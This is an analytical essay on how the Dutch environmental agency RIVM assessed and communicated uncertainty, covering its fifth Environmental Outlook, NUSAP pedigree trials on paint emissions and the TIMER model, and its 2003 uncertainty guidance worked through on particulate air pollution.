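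An open lecture on 12 January 2000 presented the findings to everyone working on the fifth Outlook. Braat told the audience that PRIMA could make the scenarios more vivid and make it easier to communicate with politicians in The Hague.

### The draft of February 2000

Three weeks later, on 3 February, the project team met to discuss a draft of the Outlook that the uncertainty researchers had read critically. The draft explicitly mentioned only five uncertainties: world trade, new technology, citizens' attitudes to the environment, European integration and spatial development. It mentioned no uncertainty about the environment itself.

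When the fifth Environmental Outlook mentioned uncertainty, it was mainly to justify leaving something out. The Outlook omitted a law because it was uncertain how the government would implement it. It also left out new plans for manure "because of uncertainty", and measures against other greenhouse gases because their effects were unclear. The reviewers found only two exceptions: a remark that the figures for some foreign emissions were less certain than those for other substances, and another that knowledge about fine dust was still developing. Readers would therefore have learned very little about how sure RIVM was of the results it had calculated.

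The draft was also inconsistent about its two scenarios, Global Competition and European Coordination. It described them in one place as "more-or-less extreme" sets of assumptions and in another as "plausible realities". Some forecasts used only one scenario, with no reason given. The team explained that it had done this where the two scenarios gave nearly the same result. The reviewers pointed out that both scenarios fitted the market optimist's view of the world, so RIVM had not explored the full range of possible futures.

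The reviewers used a passage on manure to show how the team could write differently. According to the draft, manure production would fall by 39% under Global Competition, to 50 million tonnes in 2020, and by 30% under European Coordination, to 57 million tonnes, because there would be fewer cattle and less manure per animal. The reviewers proposed saying that production would fall by 30–40%, to 50–60 million tonnes, taking into account the uncertainty about the number of cattle and the manure per head.

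The new version is easier to use because a minister can see at once that production falls by roughly a third in either case, and no longer has to wonder what a figure as exact as 39% means for a year two decades away. The rounding is a little loose, though. Both original figures imply a starting point of about 82 million tonnes, and a fall from there to 60 million would be 27%, rather than the 30% given in the same sentence.

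More seriously, the range looks more comprehensive than it is. It runs from one scenario's result to the other's, rounded outwards, but the new sentence presents it as covering the uncertainty in the number of cattle and the manure per head. The sentence no longer mentions that the range comes from two scenarios, or that RIVM had left out the new plans for manure. A range across scenarios is robust only if the scenarios differ enough, and the reviewers had just explained that these two did not. The sentence needed a few more words about what the range excluded.

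The team found it difficult to avoid weak conclusions without filling the Outlook with uncertainties that did not matter to decision-makers. The discussion ran so long that members had no time for the exercises in checking each other's chapters, so the team took the exercises away to use in its internal review.

### Thirteen analysts look back

Between June and September 2000, as the texts were being finalised, project members held eight interviews with 13 analysts with leading roles in the fifth Outlook. None agreed that knowledge is truth or that uncertainty is a sign of poor science. Four agreed that more knowledge means less uncertainty, while seven disagreed. Four thought that numbers can capture uncertainty, four did not, and the rest were neutral.

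These fairly open attitudes did not always carry over into the written text. "You cannot state 'maybe' twenty-five times on one page", one analyst said, because policy makers had to be able to read it. Another said that politicians could do nothing with the information that a major disaster might happen somewhere in the world. Both had a point, but it concerns how to word uncertainties and which ones to include. Readers can learn more from one well-placed sentence about the weakest assumption than from a "maybe" attached to every claim.

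Choosing that sentence would not have been easy, because the analysts disagreed about which sources of uncertainty mattered most. Ten of them ranked the eleven sources on van Asselt's list. Two ranked indeterminacy first, one ranked it last, and three considered it irrelevant. Two ranked societal randomness first, one ranked it tenth, and three considered it irrelevant. Seven ranked natural randomness in their top three, and the other three saw no role for it. Nobody ranked inexactness, the kind of uncertainty that a margin of error expresses, higher than fifth.

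The analysts worked on different subjects, from air pollution to consumer behaviour, and had ranked the sources with their own subjects in mind. Van Asselt and colleagues could not tell whether the rankings differed for this reason or because the analysts really disagreed. In either case, a single list of priorities for the whole institute would have suited few of them.

The analysts agreed more on specific uncertainties. Most considered the effects of pollution on people and ecosystems important, and none called them unimportant. Many also named the effectiveness of policy, developments abroad, human behaviour, emissions, technology and the economy. The analysts generally gave low ratings to disasters, conflicts and a global recession.

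Several of the uncertainties that they rated as important were left out of the calculations. One was the future of the European Union. The analysts discussed whether countries such as Turkey would join and how this would affect the economy, then assumed that it would have no significant influence before 2030. One of them called this assumption "a very disputable point of view", but it spared them from predicting the political map of Europe. The models also hardly covered how animals would respond to a poorer environment, and they left out any major change in people's values over the next 30 years, although the analysts thought behaviour mattered a great deal.

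Some had worked on alternatives. One group developed several pictures of a future with breakthrough technologies, but little of this appeared in the Outlook. Others adapted global scenarios from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, to the Netherlands, but these became a thought experiment. The CPB had no time to make new scenarios. The existing ones were four years old, and one analyst complained that they differed by only 0.6% a year. A minority defended them, arguing that estimates close to the trend are the most useful over a 30-year period and that policy makers would reject anything extreme. This may be a good reason to keep extreme scenarios out of the main forecast, but ministers still need to know which developments would make that forecast wrong.

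The analysts most readily cited lack of time, but they also admitted that other tasks had seemed more urgent or easier, or had come from the boss. Even when they did assess uncertainty, the information often got lost as results passed through the institute. "I did not even pass on the ranges, I just gave the figures", said one. The laboratory for air research put the uncertainty in deposition at 30% for squares of five by five kilometres, but colleagues who worked at another scale did not know what to do with that figure. Nobody could say how uncertain the final results were.

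The final editing removed more information about uncertainty. One group had rounded its forecasts of greenhouse gas emissions to the nearest ten to show that they were very rough. Following the usual practice in the Environmental Balance, the editors printed them to the nearest unit and so removed the only sign of uncertainty the group had given. Other analysts said that nuances had disappeared for the sake of readability, and one was no longer sure of having approved the final version.

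The analysts did see progress. The team had discussed its wording throughout the editing and used text boxes to explain methods, assumptions and uncertainties. Ideas from PRIMA helped it write about uncertainty in the first chapter. One analyst attempted an uncertainty analysis after being interviewed. But van Asselt and colleagues did not repeat their word counts or argument analysis on the finished fifth Outlook, so the evidence of improvement is mainly what its makers told the project's interviewers, three of whom were colleagues from RIVM. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the workshops from that of the scandal, which had given everyone at RIVM a reason to be careful.

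### The call for a guideline

The analysts were willing to address uncertainty but did not know how. They had dealt with it informally, by consulting colleagues and using their own judgement, and had left few records. One asked for a checklist and another for a strategy from management. Van Asselt and colleagues concluded that RIVM needed "a protocol or at least a guideline". It should set out what to do about uncertainty in each phase of an assessment, help staff decide when an uncertainty was critical, and explain how to report it to colleagues and clients. They suggested publishing it online and testing it in real studies first.

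They also wanted every project plan to reserve time and money for this work, and wanted experienced staff to act as "uncertainty analysts" for colleagues who got stuck. They proposed publishing each Outlook as two documents of equal standing, a short summary for policy and a full scientific account, so that nuances would not be lost in editing. Their report is dated April 2001. RIVM commissioned the guidance, and its development began that September, according to *Towards Guidance in Assessing and Communicating Uncertainties*.

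The researchers thought a document alone would not be enough. They described learning to manage uncertainty as a series of phases. An institute first regards uncertainty as a sign of bad work, then becomes aware of it, then learns to describe its kinds and estimate its size, and finally does all this routinely. They placed RIVM between describing and estimating, and considered this the hardest transition because the old habits were discredited and nothing had yet replaced them. RIVM's clients would have to change too, since many still expected firm answers at short notice. The researchers warned that progress would be slow and incremental, and that unrealistic expectations could frustrate it.

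## Testing NUSAP on Dutch emission figures and models

RIVM's analysts had asked for practical help, so the guidance needed methods that worked on the agency's own figures. In the years around the guidance's launch, researchers from Utrecht University and RIVM tested NUSAP, the notation that attaches a pedigree to a number. Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues describe three of these tests in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, a paper for a workshop in Maryland in August 2003. The first test was on an emission figure with 14 inputs, the second on an energy model with about 300, and the third on two forecasts from long chains of models.

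### Solvents in paint

Volatile organic compounds, or VOCs, include the solvents that evaporate from paint as it dries. They contribute to smog, and the Dutch government wanted to reduce them. The yearly emission figure starts with paint sales in five sectors, including industry and do-it-yourself, which the paint producers' umbrella organisation reports. Statistics Netherlands supplies the volume of imported paint, but only as one total for all types, so analysts have to assume what percentage of it is VOCs and how it divides among the sectors. Experts also guess how much thinner painters add in each sector.

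RIVM had commissioned a procedure for examining such figures, which Risbey, van der Sluijs and Ravetz (2001) set out in *A Protocol for Assessment of Uncertainty and Strength of Emissions Data*. They designed it for the Environmental Balance, the report that De Kwaadsteniet had attacked, and wanted it to give a fairly rapid diagnosis. An interviewer first warns the expert about common errors of judgement, such as overconfidence. The two then discuss the strengths and weaknesses of each input, and the expert scores it from 0 to 4 on four criteria:

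- **Proxy:** how close the thing measured is to the thing one wants to know.
- **Empirical basis:** whether the number comes from direct measurements, from calculation or from a guess.
- **Method:** how well specialists regard the way of collecting and processing the data.
- **Validation:** whether anyone has checked the number against independent data.

The expert then estimates how far off each input might be, as a probability distribution. This order makes sense because someone who has just admitted that nobody ever checked a number will probably give it a wider range.

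These are some of the scores from the paint study:

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Sales of industrial paint | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Volume of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Thinner added to industrial paint | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thinner added to do-it-yourself paint | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
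| VOC percentage of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

Strength is the sum of the four scores divided by the maximum of 16. For the VOC percentage of imported paint, this gives 4.5 / 16, or about 0.28. The Dutch knew fairly well how much paint they imported but had little knowledge of its VOC content.

### Strength against influence

The next step was a Monte Carlo analysis, with inputs drawn from the expert's distributions. The average total for 1998 was 52 kilotonnes of VOCs, and 95% of the results fell within about 15% of it, or roughly 44 to 60 kilotonnes. The runs also showed how much of the variation in the total came from each input.

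The researchers then plotted each input on a "diagnostic diagram". The vertical axis shows the input's share of the variation in the total, and the horizontal axis shows its strength, from strong on the left to weak on the right. The inputs to worry about are both weak and influential, and they fall in the top right, the danger zone.

The assumed VOC percentage of imported paint came out as the most serious problem. In their full account, *Uncertainty assessment of VOC emissions from paint in The Netherlands*, Van der Sluijs, Risbey and Ravetz (2005) call it the weakest spot in the monitoring. If imports came to 60 kilotonnes (an invented figure), raising the assumed percentage from 20 to 30 would add 6 kilotonnes, more than a tenth of the national total. The thinner in do-it-yourself paint had an even lower strength but was not among the important uncertainties. Those also included the thinner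 added to industrial paint, the overlap between the import and sales statistics, and imports too small for the statistics to record.

A graph with an error bar would have shown 52 kilotonnes, plus or minus 15%, but not that eight of the twelve inputs with published scores had a 0 for validation, including all five estimates of thinner use. The 15% came from experts' opinions about numbers, most of which nobody had checked. An official who wanted a better figure would also not have known from the graph to start with the contents of imported tins, which a laboratory could test.

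Some of this credit belongs to the sensitivity analysis, which would have ranked the inputs by influence without any pedigree scores. The scores separated strong inputs from weak ones, but the six weak inputs all scored between 0.25 and 0.31, so only their influence could show which to improve first. The pedigree scores did show that the most influential input was also badly founded, so research on it was likely to be worthwhile.

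The interviews may have been as useful as the diagram, because they revealed five disputable assumptions in the calculation, 15 sources of error and four possible motives for bias. The list of data suppliers shows one potential conflict of interest, since the paint producers' own organisation reported the sales figures while the government was trying to cut emissions from paint.

Risbey and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does little to examine whether the calculation has the right structure, on the assumption that this matters less for emission data than in other fields. That assumption is reasonable for paint, where the calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, but it would be a poor one for an energy model.

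### An energy model with 300 parameters

TIMER is the energy part of IMAGE, RIVM's model of the global environment. It had helped to produce the IPCC's emission scenarios, and the trial used one of these, B1. The researchers had added a fifth criterion, theoretical understanding, because theory about how energy systems develop was still at an early stage. Scoring all 300 of TIMER's parameters on five criteria would have required 1,500 scores from each expert, which was not feasible.

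They therefore did the sensitivity analysis first and used it to decide what the experts should score. In the paint study, the experts had supplied a distribution for every input. For TIMER, the researchers let each parameter vary between half and one and a half times its usual value, and used a method that the statistician Max Morris had published in 1991. The method gives every parameter a random value and runs the model once. It then changes one parameter, reruns the model, records how much the projected carbon dioxide emissions change, and moves on to the next parameter, leaving the previous one at its new value. One pass through 300 parameters takes 301 runs. Further passes from other starting points show whether a parameter's effect depends on the values of the others, as it did for a large number of parameters in TIMER.

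The most influential parts of the model included population, economic activity, the size and cost of fossil fuel reserves, and the rate at which technology improves. The researchers kept the parameters that the Morris analysis had picked out and added those that one of the modellers considered key uncertainties, for a total of 39. They grouped similar parameters on 18 cards.

Nineteen specialists in energy economics, energy systems and uncertainty assessment came to a workshop and split into three groups. Each group discussed the cards one at a time, and then the participants filled in their own scores, up to 195 each. They also noted whether a parameter was "value-laden", meaning that optimism, pessimism or political considerations could influence the estimate.

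The researchers regarded disagreement among experts as part of the uncertainty, so they did not ask for a consensus. They plotted the experts' scores in "kite diagrams", which have one axis for each criterion. On each axis, green extends to the lowest score that anyone gave, amber extends from there to the highest, and the rest is red. A wide amber band means that the experts disagreed. When a single low score shrank the green area considerably, the researchers added a light green area to show the result without that score. This is fair as long as readers see both versions, since the dissenter may have known something the others did not.

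Three parameters came close to the danger zone on the diagnostic diagram: structural change (the shift within each economic sector towards activities that need more or less energy), the population scenario, and the rate at which energy efficiency improves without higher prices to encourage it. All three had a large effect on projected emissions and a weak to moderate strength. The emission scenario would have shown readers a curve for carbon dioxide and perhaps a range around it, but not that the curve depended heavily on these three parameters.

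The ranking is less secure than the one for paint. The researchers varied every parameter by the same 50% either way, so a parameter's position on the vertical axis shows how strongly the model responds to it, not how uncertain its value is. They also noted that if scientists understand a process poorly, the model probably represents it poorly too, and a better version might be more sensitive to it. Their example was a parameter for the depletion of nuclear fuel, which had a moderate influence and a strength between almost none and weak.

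This problem also affects the selection of parameters. The 261 parameters without a card mostly had little influence in TIMER as it stood, but some may have seemed unimportant because the model represented them too crudely. Asking a modeller to suggest others partly guarded against this.

NUSAP's developers have been inconsistent about whether it suits complex models. *Uncertainty assessment of the IMAGE/TIMER B1 CO2 emissions scenario* (2001) concluded that NUSAP can be applied to them "in a meaningful way". Yet van der Sluijs, Janssen and colleagues (2004), in the tool catalogue of the *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication*, listed as one of NUSAP's weaknesses that it works only for simple calculations with few parameters. PBL's *Strengths and limitations*, a page of its online guidance, has the same sentence. The TIMER trial suggests that experts can score a few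 dozen parameters of a complex model if another method first selects them, but the results then depend on how well that method selects them.

Besides scoring pedigree, the TIMER team went through a checklist for model quality and compared the results of the six energy models behind the IPCC scenarios. The comparison gave some idea of how much the results depend on a model's structure, which can't be learned by scoring its parameters one by one. *Uncertainty, assumptions, and value commitments in the knowledge base* (van der Sluijs, 2006) reports that the six models produced very different results even when given the same scenario.

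### Assumptions in the fifth Outlook

In the third trial, the researchers returned to the fifth Environmental Outlook, whose analysts could not say how uncertain their final results were. They chose two of the Outlook's hundreds of indicators: the change in the length of the growing season, and the number of deaths and emergency hospital admissions due to ozone in the air.

The growing season and ozone results both came from chains of models. The output of one model often did not fit the next, so analysts had bridged the gaps with assumptions. The researchers looked for these assumptions in documents and staff interviews, then asked workshop participants to complete the list. They found 23 assumptions for the growing season, of which the participants selected 7 as the most important, and 24 for ozone, of which they selected 14.

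Participants scored each assumption from 0 to 2, using criteria that included how plausible it was, whether other experts and interested parties would have made the same choice, how many alternatives there were, and whether the analyst had chosen it for lack of time or money. The last criterion is unusual in a method for assessing evidence, but it suits an institute whose staff most readily cited lack of time to explain what they had left out.

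For the growing season, the weak links included the choice of climate model and the assumptions that the Outlook's economic scenarios suited the Netherlands and that its range of global emissions was suitable. The weakness in the economic scenarios supports an earlier objection from critics of the draft, who said its two scenarios were too alike. For ozone, the weak links were the assumptions that background levels around the world would stay constant for 30 years and that all the uncertainty in the result came from one number, the extra risk of illness or death at a given exposure. An error bar based on that number alone would have left out the uncertainty from the rest of the chain, including the assumption about background ozone.

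This trial had a weaker check on the experts' judgments than the other two. Testing an assumption often means building a new model, so a full sensitivity analysis was not feasible. Instead, the participants who judged whether an assumption was weak also estimated its influence. PBL warns that the results may depend on who takes part and how the facilitator runs the session, and that the method provides no clear way to handle wide disagreement among participants.

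### Adding up the scores

A statistician could object to the way these studies calculate strength. Adding the pedigree scores and dividing by the maximum treats every step between scores as equally large, but the scores are ordinal, so they only give an order. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 1 is better than a 0, but the two steps may not be the same size.

In the paint study, the scores for do-it-yourself paint sales and for the volume of imported paint both total 13 out of 16. From high to low, the first has scores of 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, and the second has 4, 4, 3 and 2. They tie only if the step from 2 to 2.5 is worth as much as the step from 3.5 to 4. If the lower step matters more, the sales figure should rank higher. Adding scores also lets high ones make up for a very low one. Sales of ship paint had a strength of 0.7 even though nobody had validated them.

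The developers reply that users need not average the scores. In the tool catalogue, van der Sluijs and colleagues call averaging expert opinion controversial and recommend kite diagrams partly because the diagrams avoid it. A kite diagram shows each criterion separately, with the full range of its scores. The catalogue also suggests using several experts to make the scores less subjective. PBL's *Guidance on application* adds that interviewers should always ask for and record the reasons behind a score, and find out whether disagreement comes from competing schools of thought.

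This answers the objection for kites but not for the diagnostic diagram, which needs a single number for strength. The TIMER version averages scores over criteria and experts, then adds error bars of one standard deviation. Both the averages and the error bars assume equal steps between scores.

How much this matters depends on the case. The VOC percentage of imported paint scored below the import volume on all four criteria. It also scored below all the sales figures on three criteria and no higher than any of them on the fourth, so one can call it weak without combining the scores. The three TIMER parameters were only close to the danger zone, with a strength between weak and moderate, so a different way of combining the scores could change which ones look worrying. It would be safer to use the diagram to find candidates for research, then read their separate scores and the reasons for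 them before spending money.

Low scores can also cause offence. The tool catalogue warns against reading them as a sign of bad research, because they reflect the limits of knowledge in a field. For example, the expert who guessed the amount of thinner used by painters may have made the best guess available.

### The cost in expert time

An interview takes one to five hours per expert, depending on the number of parameters and the complexity of the case, according to PBL's *Required resources*. A workshop should last a day to a day and a half. Both also need a lot of preparation and someone skilled at interviewing experts or leading a structured discussion. For a group the size of TIMER's, a workshop of that length would take 19 to 28 working days of the experts' time, not counting the organisers' work or the sensitivity analysis.

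That may be a reasonable amount of work for a model that an institute will use for years, but it is far too much for each of the hundreds of indicators in an Outlook, so most figures would get a much lighter treatment or none. There is also little evidence that the work is worthwhile. The people who ran the trials had developed the method, and their 2003 paper does not report whether anyone went on to improve the weak inputs or whether better data changed the totals.

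The tool catalogue allows a quicker version, a "back of the envelope" sketch in which analysts score their own numbers. But it warns that people tend to give high scores to figures that they or their institute produced. To counter this, it recommends bringing in trained facilitators and assigning the scores in an open process, which adds back some of the work the sketch saves.

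## The 2003 checklist, worked through on particulate air pollution

Project teams also needed a quick way to find out which uncertainties deserved as much work as a NUSAP workshop, and the 2003 guidance was meant to provide one. Five of its authors later published a worked example on particulate matter, the mixture of fine particles in the air that the Dutch call *fijn stof* (fine dust).

### Questions instead of a protocol

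RIVM commissioned the guidance, and its staff helped to write it. Peter Janssen of the agency and Jeroen van der Sluijs of Utrecht University directed the work. Twelve people from six organisations wrote the longest questionnaire, the Detailed Guidance, including Funtowicz and Ravetz, who invented NUSAP. More than 25 uncertainty specialists contributed to the guidance as a whole, according to PBL's *Web application Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (2005).

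The specialists discussed a first sketch in October 2001 and turned it into a detailed questionnaire. RIVM staff saw this draft in November and, as Janssen and colleagues report, wanted something shorter that also suggested what to do about the uncertainties they found. The authors therefore planned two short forms and a list of suggested actions for 2002, and kept the long questionnaire for teams that needed it and had time for it.

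Van Asselt and colleagues had asked for "a protocol or at least a guideline", and van der Sluijs and colleagues chose to write a guideline. They wanted analysts to notice their own choices, argue for them and write them down. Many of these choices, such as what to count as part of the problem, have no correct answer that a protocol could prescribe. The Detailed Guidance also warns that rigid use could mislead analysts or give them "a false sense of security", because any such tool will leave out some important issues.

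### From a tick-box to a method

The guidance has five parts, which lead from a quick check to specific methods:

| Part | Length | What the analyst does | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-checklist | 24 pages, with the quickscan questionnaire | Judges how well the team has covered six topics | The quickscan question on any topic that needs more work |
| Quickscan questionnaire | See above | Answers more specific questions and ticks features of the problem | The matching hints |
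| Hints and actions list | About 70 pages | Looks up what an answer implies | Sections of the Detailed Guidance or the tool catalogue |
| Detailed Guidance | About 70 pages | Works through the long questionnaire and the uncertainty matrix | The tool catalogue |
| Tool catalogue | About 60 pages | Chooses a method | Handbooks, software and experts |

The 24-page count is for the Dutch version, Janssen and van der Sluijs's *RIVM/MNP Leidraad voor omgaan met onzekerheden* (2002). In university records, the hints list, by Janssen, Petersen and colleagues (2003), and the Detailed Guidance are both 71 pages long, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The whole set is probably about 200 pages long, and most teams would need only the first 24.

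Suppose a team forecasts that the air beside a busy road will contain 39 micrograms of fine dust per cubic metre, and the legal limit is 40. In the mini-checklist, the team reads a short description of good practice on each topic and ticks whether it has done this "mostly", "partly" or "hardly". It then says whether the topic needs more work and gives a reason either way. *Guidance for uncertainty assessment and communication*, the revised edition by Petersen, Janssen and colleagues (2013), uses this layout. If the team says that the mapping of uncertainties needs more work, the form refers it to question 5 of the quickscan.

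The team ticks a box there because its estimate is close to a legal limit. The hint for this box, which Janssen and colleagues reproduce from the 2003 edition, is to pay extra attention to that estimate. The team should work out whether the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge or from variability, how it affects compliance with the limit, and whether anyone can reduce it. If the forecast could be wrong by 5 micrograms, the team doesn't know whether the road will comply, and readers couldn't tell this from a report that gave only the 39.

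The paper version was awkward to use because it had so many cross-references. In February 2005 the agency launched a web version that links the parts, draws up a prioritised list of actions and saves a record of the session for reviewers. According to an announcement on the project's website, *Interactive Web application of Uncertainty Guidance instruments* (Jeroen, 2005), Petersen was to fill it in publicly for a study of the causes of climate change, and anyone could log in as a guest to look.

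The best questions in the Detailed Guidance are ones a team close to its deadline would rather avoid, such as "Who might/would disagree with the main results and why?" and "Would results come out differently if the burden of proof was reversed?" Another, "Is RIVM/MNP devoting the right amount of attention to this problem?", gives staff an opening to criticise their managers' priorities.

Other questions are less useful. For instance, analysts rate their confidence in the main results as low, medium or high, but these levels are undefined, so two teams could both tick "medium" and mean quite different things.

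### What counts as the problem, and for whom

In their 2008 paper, van der Sluijs and colleagues applied the guidance to the question of how different policies on particulate matter would affect public health. Studies had linked these particles to effects ranging from slightly weaker lungs to death from heart disease or lung cancer. The usual measures are PM10, which covers particles up to 10 micrometres across, and PM2.5, which covers those up to 2.5 micrometres.

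Much of their material came from an expert workshop on 20 May 2005, which Kloprogge and van der Sluijs (2006) describe in a Dutch report. The agency and Utrecht University brought together Dutch experts on particulate matter and health for a morning. Participants typed their answers anonymously and simultaneously on networked computers, so that senior or talkative people could not dominate. Each survey question received 13 answers. The organisers mainly wanted material for a style guide on communicating uncertainty and for a later survey of readers, so the workshop did not test the checklist.

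The first of the guidance's six topics is problem framing. Van der Sluijs and colleagues found four views in the policy debate about what caused the harm. Three were that the main cause was PM2.5, PM10, or specific particles from traffic, such as diesel soot. The fourth was that the problem was mainly social and economic. There is some reason to take this view seriously, because people in poor neighbourhoods next to motorways breathe dirty air but may also have more traffic noise, worse housing and a worse diet, all of which researchers had linked to heart or lung disease. Attempts to correct for such factors had strengthened the evidence that particles were responsible, but van der Sluijs and colleagues could not yet rule out that other causes together explained most of the harm.

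A government that blames soot would put filters on diesel engines, while one that blames poverty might spend the money on housing. The questions an assessment needs to address also depend on the stage that policy has reached. The United States had regulated PM2.5 since 1997, so assessments there had moved on to whether the rules worked and how accurate the emission data were. In the European Union, where such rules were only due to take effect in 2008, whether a new standard was justified was a more pressing question.

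The Detailed Guidance includes a rough rule for deciding which uncertainties to focus on. The analyst scores how far people agree on the knowledge needed to solve the problem and on norms and values. If they agree on values but not on knowledge, the analyst should concentrate on weakly supported claims and on recognised ignorance, meaning uncertainty that nobody can describe with probabilities or scenarios. Particulate matter fits this case fairly well, because scientists and policy makers broadly agreed that it needed regulation but did not agree on which particles caused the harm.

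The next topic is stakeholder involvement, which the example covers only thinly. Van der Sluijs and colleagues mention the public review of proposed American air quality standards and the more than one hundred stakeholder meetings of Clean Air for Europe, a European Union programme. But they do not list the Dutch stakeholders or say what any of them could have added to an assessment.

The Detailed Guidance would have helped with such a list. It suggests counting how often each group appears in newspaper clippings, or asking each party to name others, especially its opponents, until no new names come up. It acknowledges that people who are not organised may still be missed. Here, these could easily be the residents of poor neighbourhoods next to motorways, whose circumstances were the basis of the fourth view.

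### Size, poison and the state of knowledge

The third item on the checklist is the choice of indicators, the quantities that a study reports. PM10 and PM2.5 are convenient indicators because particle size is relatively easy to measure. The particles' chemistry and surface may matter more for health, but are difficult to monitor.

Suppose the air in a city contains 20 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, of which 2 are soot. Cleaner power stations would remove 3 micrograms of sulphate, cutting PM2.5 by 15%. Filters on diesel engines would remove half the soot, cutting PM2.5 by 5%. The power stations are the better choice if all particles are equally harmful, but the filters are better if soot does most of the damage. In the second case, a minister who looked only at PM2.5 would wrongly choose the power stations, however accurately PM2.5 was measured.

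The fourth topic is whether the available knowledge is good enough to answer the question. Van der Sluijs and colleagues found that the statistical link between particles and illness was consistent, but the biological evidence was weak. There were several plausible explanations of how particles harm the body and no way yet to tell which was right. Only a few studies had followed large groups of people for many years, mostly in the United States, and it was unclear whether their results held elsewhere. It was also hard to establish how much people inhale, which depends on where they spend their time. Modelled concentrations often disagreed with measurements, and the measurements were often unreliable or unrepresentative of a larger area.

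The workshop participants were similarly cautious about the theory. Eight of the 13 said that scientists understood only parts of the system, four said that scientists had just some idea of how it worked, and one said that scientists understood the main mechanisms. Participants rated the data somewhat higher. Five thought there was considerable information, six thought there was information with limitations, and two thought there was little.

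Yet ten of the 13 rejected the idea that scientists should give no numbers for the health effects. They evidently thought scientists could publish a number and still be frank about how little supports it.

### Eight sources of uncertainty in the matrix

The fifth topic is the mapping of uncertainties. From the workshop and a 2005 impact assessment by the European Commission, van der Sluijs and colleagues drew up a list of eight sources that mattered for policy:

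- which particles, or which other pollutants or stresses, cause the health effects
- how many deaths result from exposure to fine particles
- how the risk differs between groups, such as the old and the young
- how much long-term exposure adds to the number of people with bronchitis
- how the weather varies from year to year
- how accurate the emission data are
- how secondary organic particles behave, which scientists understood poorly
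- how large the measurement errors are

The experts ranked the cause of the effects first, the number of deaths second and the differences between groups third. The ranking came from a vote in which each participant chose five items from a brainstorm and scored them from five points down to one. Many items overlapped, but the organisers had no time to merge them before the vote, so they merged them afterwards.

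The participants chose what scientific reports should tell policy makers. The 2008 paper presents their choices as a ranking of the uncertainties themselves, which is slightly different. An expert might want a report to mention the risk to the elderly because readers care about it, even if the expert doesn't consider it the third-largest uncertainty.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues then placed all eight sources in the uncertainty matrix, a table that sorts uncertainties by where they occur, how severe they are and what they come from. They put five in the row for model structure, meaning the relationships a model assumes.

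One of the five sources of uncertainty was which particles cause the harm. In this row they classed it as scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance, but not as statistical uncertainty. They attributed it to lack of knowledge, rated the supporting evidence as weak and judged that value-laden choices played a large role. They also entered it under expert judgement and model parameters, so a single source of uncertainty can fill much of the table.

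They were more confident about the number of deaths. Of the five sources in the model-structure row, it was the only one they classed as statistical uncertainty, though they also classed it as scenario uncertainty, and they rated its evidence the strongest. They classed the differences between groups as recognised ignorance with weak evidence, due partly to lack of knowledge and partly to variability, since people differ in how vulnerable they are. They also classed the poorly understood organic particles as recognised ignorance.

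The authors put measurement errors and emission data in the row for data, mainly as statistical uncertainty. They thought that these and the weather naturally varied too much for research to remove the uncertainty completely. The printed matrix also contains the labels i and j, which match none of the eight items in the list and are presumably mistakes.

They concluded from these entries that the usual statistical methods were not enough. Four of the five sources of uncertainty in the model-structure row involved recognised ignorance, and a statistical analysis generally takes the model's structure as given. The tool catalogue lists forgetting this as a typical pitfall of Monte Carlo analysis.

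Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model assumes each microgram of PM2.5 raises yearly deaths by 0.6%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. In a country with 130,000 deaths a year, removing one microgram of sulphate would prevent about 780 deaths, with a range of 520 to 1,040. But if sulphate is harmless, the true number is zero. No number of Monte Carlo runs would produce that result, because every run assumes that all particles are equally harmful.

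Van der Sluijs and colleagues say Clean Air for Europe's sensitivity analyses concentrated on factors such as energy demand, farm production, emissions and the choice of targets. None of these was in the workshop's top three.

### Does the conclusion hold?

The matrix is weak evidence for this conclusion, because its entries are the authors' own judgement. Recognised ignorance is by definition what cannot be described statistically, so the conclusion followed once they had placed most of the model-structure problems in that category. Under their own rule, analysts should also look for recognised ignorance when values are agreed and knowledge is disputed, so it is not surprising that they found some.

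Under the Detailed Guidance, analysts should make their entries easier to check by marking each one A, B or C for importance and explaining it in a second table, with references where appropriate. The 2008 paper has neither the marks nor the explanations, so readers can't tell why the authors classed the number of deaths partly as statistical uncertainty but not the differences between groups, which epidemiologists also study with statistics. The missing explanations are more of a problem because, according to the Detailed Guidance, judging how deep an uncertainty goes is often subjective.

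A statistician could also reply that Monte Carlo analysis can cover more than one model. In the tool catalogue, van der Sluijs and colleagues describe a switch that selects different equations in different runs. In the sulphate example, half the runs could treat sulphate as harmful and half as harmless. The average would fall to 390 deaths prevented, and the range would include zero. But the 390 depends on this even split. The method works if experts can list the possible models and say how likely each is.

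The workshop provides some evidence on whether they could. Participants had to say how well one could set up a model linking emissions of fine dust to health risks:

| Answer | Votes |
|---|---|
| We know the right structure | 0 |
| We know the alternatives and can give each a probability | 1 |
| We know the alternatives and can rank them by plausibility | 3 |
| We know the alternatives but cannot rank them | 4 |
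| We can think of some structures, but there may be others | 5 |
| We cannot think of any structure | 0 |

Only one of the 13 thought it possible to give the probabilities the statistician would need. This vote supports the conclusion better than the matrix does, because it comes from a wider group and does not depend on where the authors put each source. But the vote was small, and it took place within half an hour of presentations by van der Sluijs and Petersen, who had helped write the guidance. The presentations may have encouraged people to think of deep uncertainty.

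For the question of which particles cause harm, the conclusion is convincing given what was known in 2005. The paper's stronger claim, that the dominant uncertainties in the whole case are very hard to quantify reliably, is more doubtful. The three uncertainties it ranks highest include the number of deaths, which the paper describes as partly statistical.

Readers can learn more about particulate matter than about the guidance from this example. People who had helped write the checklist applied it retrospectively to a well-known controversy. They showed that its six topics can help organize a messy debate and that using it raises questions that an error bar does not cover. They could not show whether an ordinary project team would have found the same uncertainties, how long the work would have taken, or whether the team's report would have changed.

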